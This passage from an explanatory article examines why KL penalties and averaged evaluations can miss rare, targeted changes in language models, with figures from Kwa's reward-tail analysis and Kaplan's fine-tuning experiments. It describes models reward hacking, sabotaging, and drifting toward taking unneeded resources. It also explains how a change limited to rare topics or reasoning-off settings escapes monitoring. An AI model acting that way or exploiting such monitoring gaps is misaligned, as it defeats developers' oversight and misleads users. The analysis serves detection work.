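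| Reward of the rare answers | How often the tuned model gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

When rewards have a heavy tail, the model can get the same extra reward with ever less divergence by making the exploit rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can become arbitrarily large while the divergence approaches zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the answers end up no better than the reference model's. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this, because there is almost no divergence to penalise.

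If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the penalty works as intended, and gradually weakening it can keep improving the answers, provided quality has no upper limit. The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a fixed value, because the model can then get more reward mainly by making its exploits more extreme.

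Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with the highest possible reward. The best they found was so unlikely under the reference model that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and added about 0.02 to the reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but errors in practice are probably related to true quality, so they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason this kind of training has worked so far.

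Models have since exploited faulty rewards in realistic training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on rewards for coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Further safety training made its answers look good on chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour continued when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The experiment did not isolate the effect of a KL penalty, but it shows how a change can remain in one kind of situation after disappearing from another.

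### One question in 10,000

Suppose users ask a model 10,000 questions equally often, and an organisation gets the model to answer one of them correctly 1% of the time instead of 99%. The KL divergence on that question is 4.5, but the average over all the questions is only 0.00045.

Now suppose that nobody has planted anything, and an ordinary update lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 89% on every question. The average divergence is 0.00054, which is more than a complete reversal on one topic produces, even though the change on each question is barely noticeable. If the developer capped the average divergence at 0.01, an organisation could reverse 22 answers without reaching the cap.

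A fixed penalty is harder to exploit than a cap on the average. Both the reward and the penalty weight each question by how often it comes up, so reversing a rare answer requires as large a reward difference as reversing a common one. But as Kwa and colleagues note, developers often adjust $\beta$ to keep the average divergence near a target, and a change confined to a few rare questions barely affects that average. Training also measures divergence only on the questions it includes, so no penalty applies directly to a topic that is absent from the fine-tuning data.

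Testing a random sample of questions is not much better. A sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including the affected question, and the developer would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Yet a chatbot that answered 100 million questions a day would give 10,000 people a day the wrong answer. As with the lender's applicants, measuring the largest change instead of the average helps only if the test includes the affected question.

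### An overall score that missed the change

Kaplan's experiments show that an average over even a few topics can hide a change in a model's behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and trained another copy on correct answers to the same questions. A preliminary run tested seven aspects of the models' behaviour with 282 questions. The harmful training lowered the overall share of acceptable answers by 2.6 percentage points, well within the range of random variation.

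But on questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources and powers it doesn't need, the share fell by about 18 points. If the seven aspects counted equally, this fall alone would lower the average by 2.6 points. With 10,000 equally weighted topics, it would lower the average by less than 0.002 points.

Kaplan had chosen self-interest because it showed a large change. Choosing a topic for that reason tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment. The share of acceptable answers was 96.6% after correct training and 84.5% after harmful training. This difference of 12 percentage points was smaller than before but clearly larger than chance would produce.

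A developer can ask the right questions and still miss the change if the test conditions are wrong. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its share of acceptable answers on self-interest and that of a model that had only correct training.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
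|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, a model whose behaviour had changed by 30 points with reasoning off would have passed a test with reasoning on. Kaplan recommends testing both settings because many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

Kaplan also tracked an internal signal that researchers associate with power-seeking. The signal moved steadily as the share of harmful answers increased, even at levels where the model's answers with reasoning on did not change. However, training on correct medical advice alone caused about twice as much movement as the harmful answers added. A cap on this drift tight enough to stop the harmful change would therefore have blocked the harmless training first.

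Kaplan studied two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so the figures may not apply to large commercial systems, but they give some idea of how much testing topic-by-topic monitoring would require. With 30 questions on one aspect of behaviour, each in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect changes as small as about 3 points with reasoning on, but the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. The same test on 10,000 topics would need 1.8 million prompts for each version of the model, and at the usual 5% significance level it would raise about 500 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

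A developer could use fewer prompts by starting with topics known to be targeted. Marchl and colleagues report that the Pravda network's 6.3 million articles in 2025 repeated only 115 false claims, so testing all 115 claims the same way would take about 21,000 prompts. This would cover a campaign that researchers have already found, but they might never notice a quieter organisation that planted a few hundred documents.
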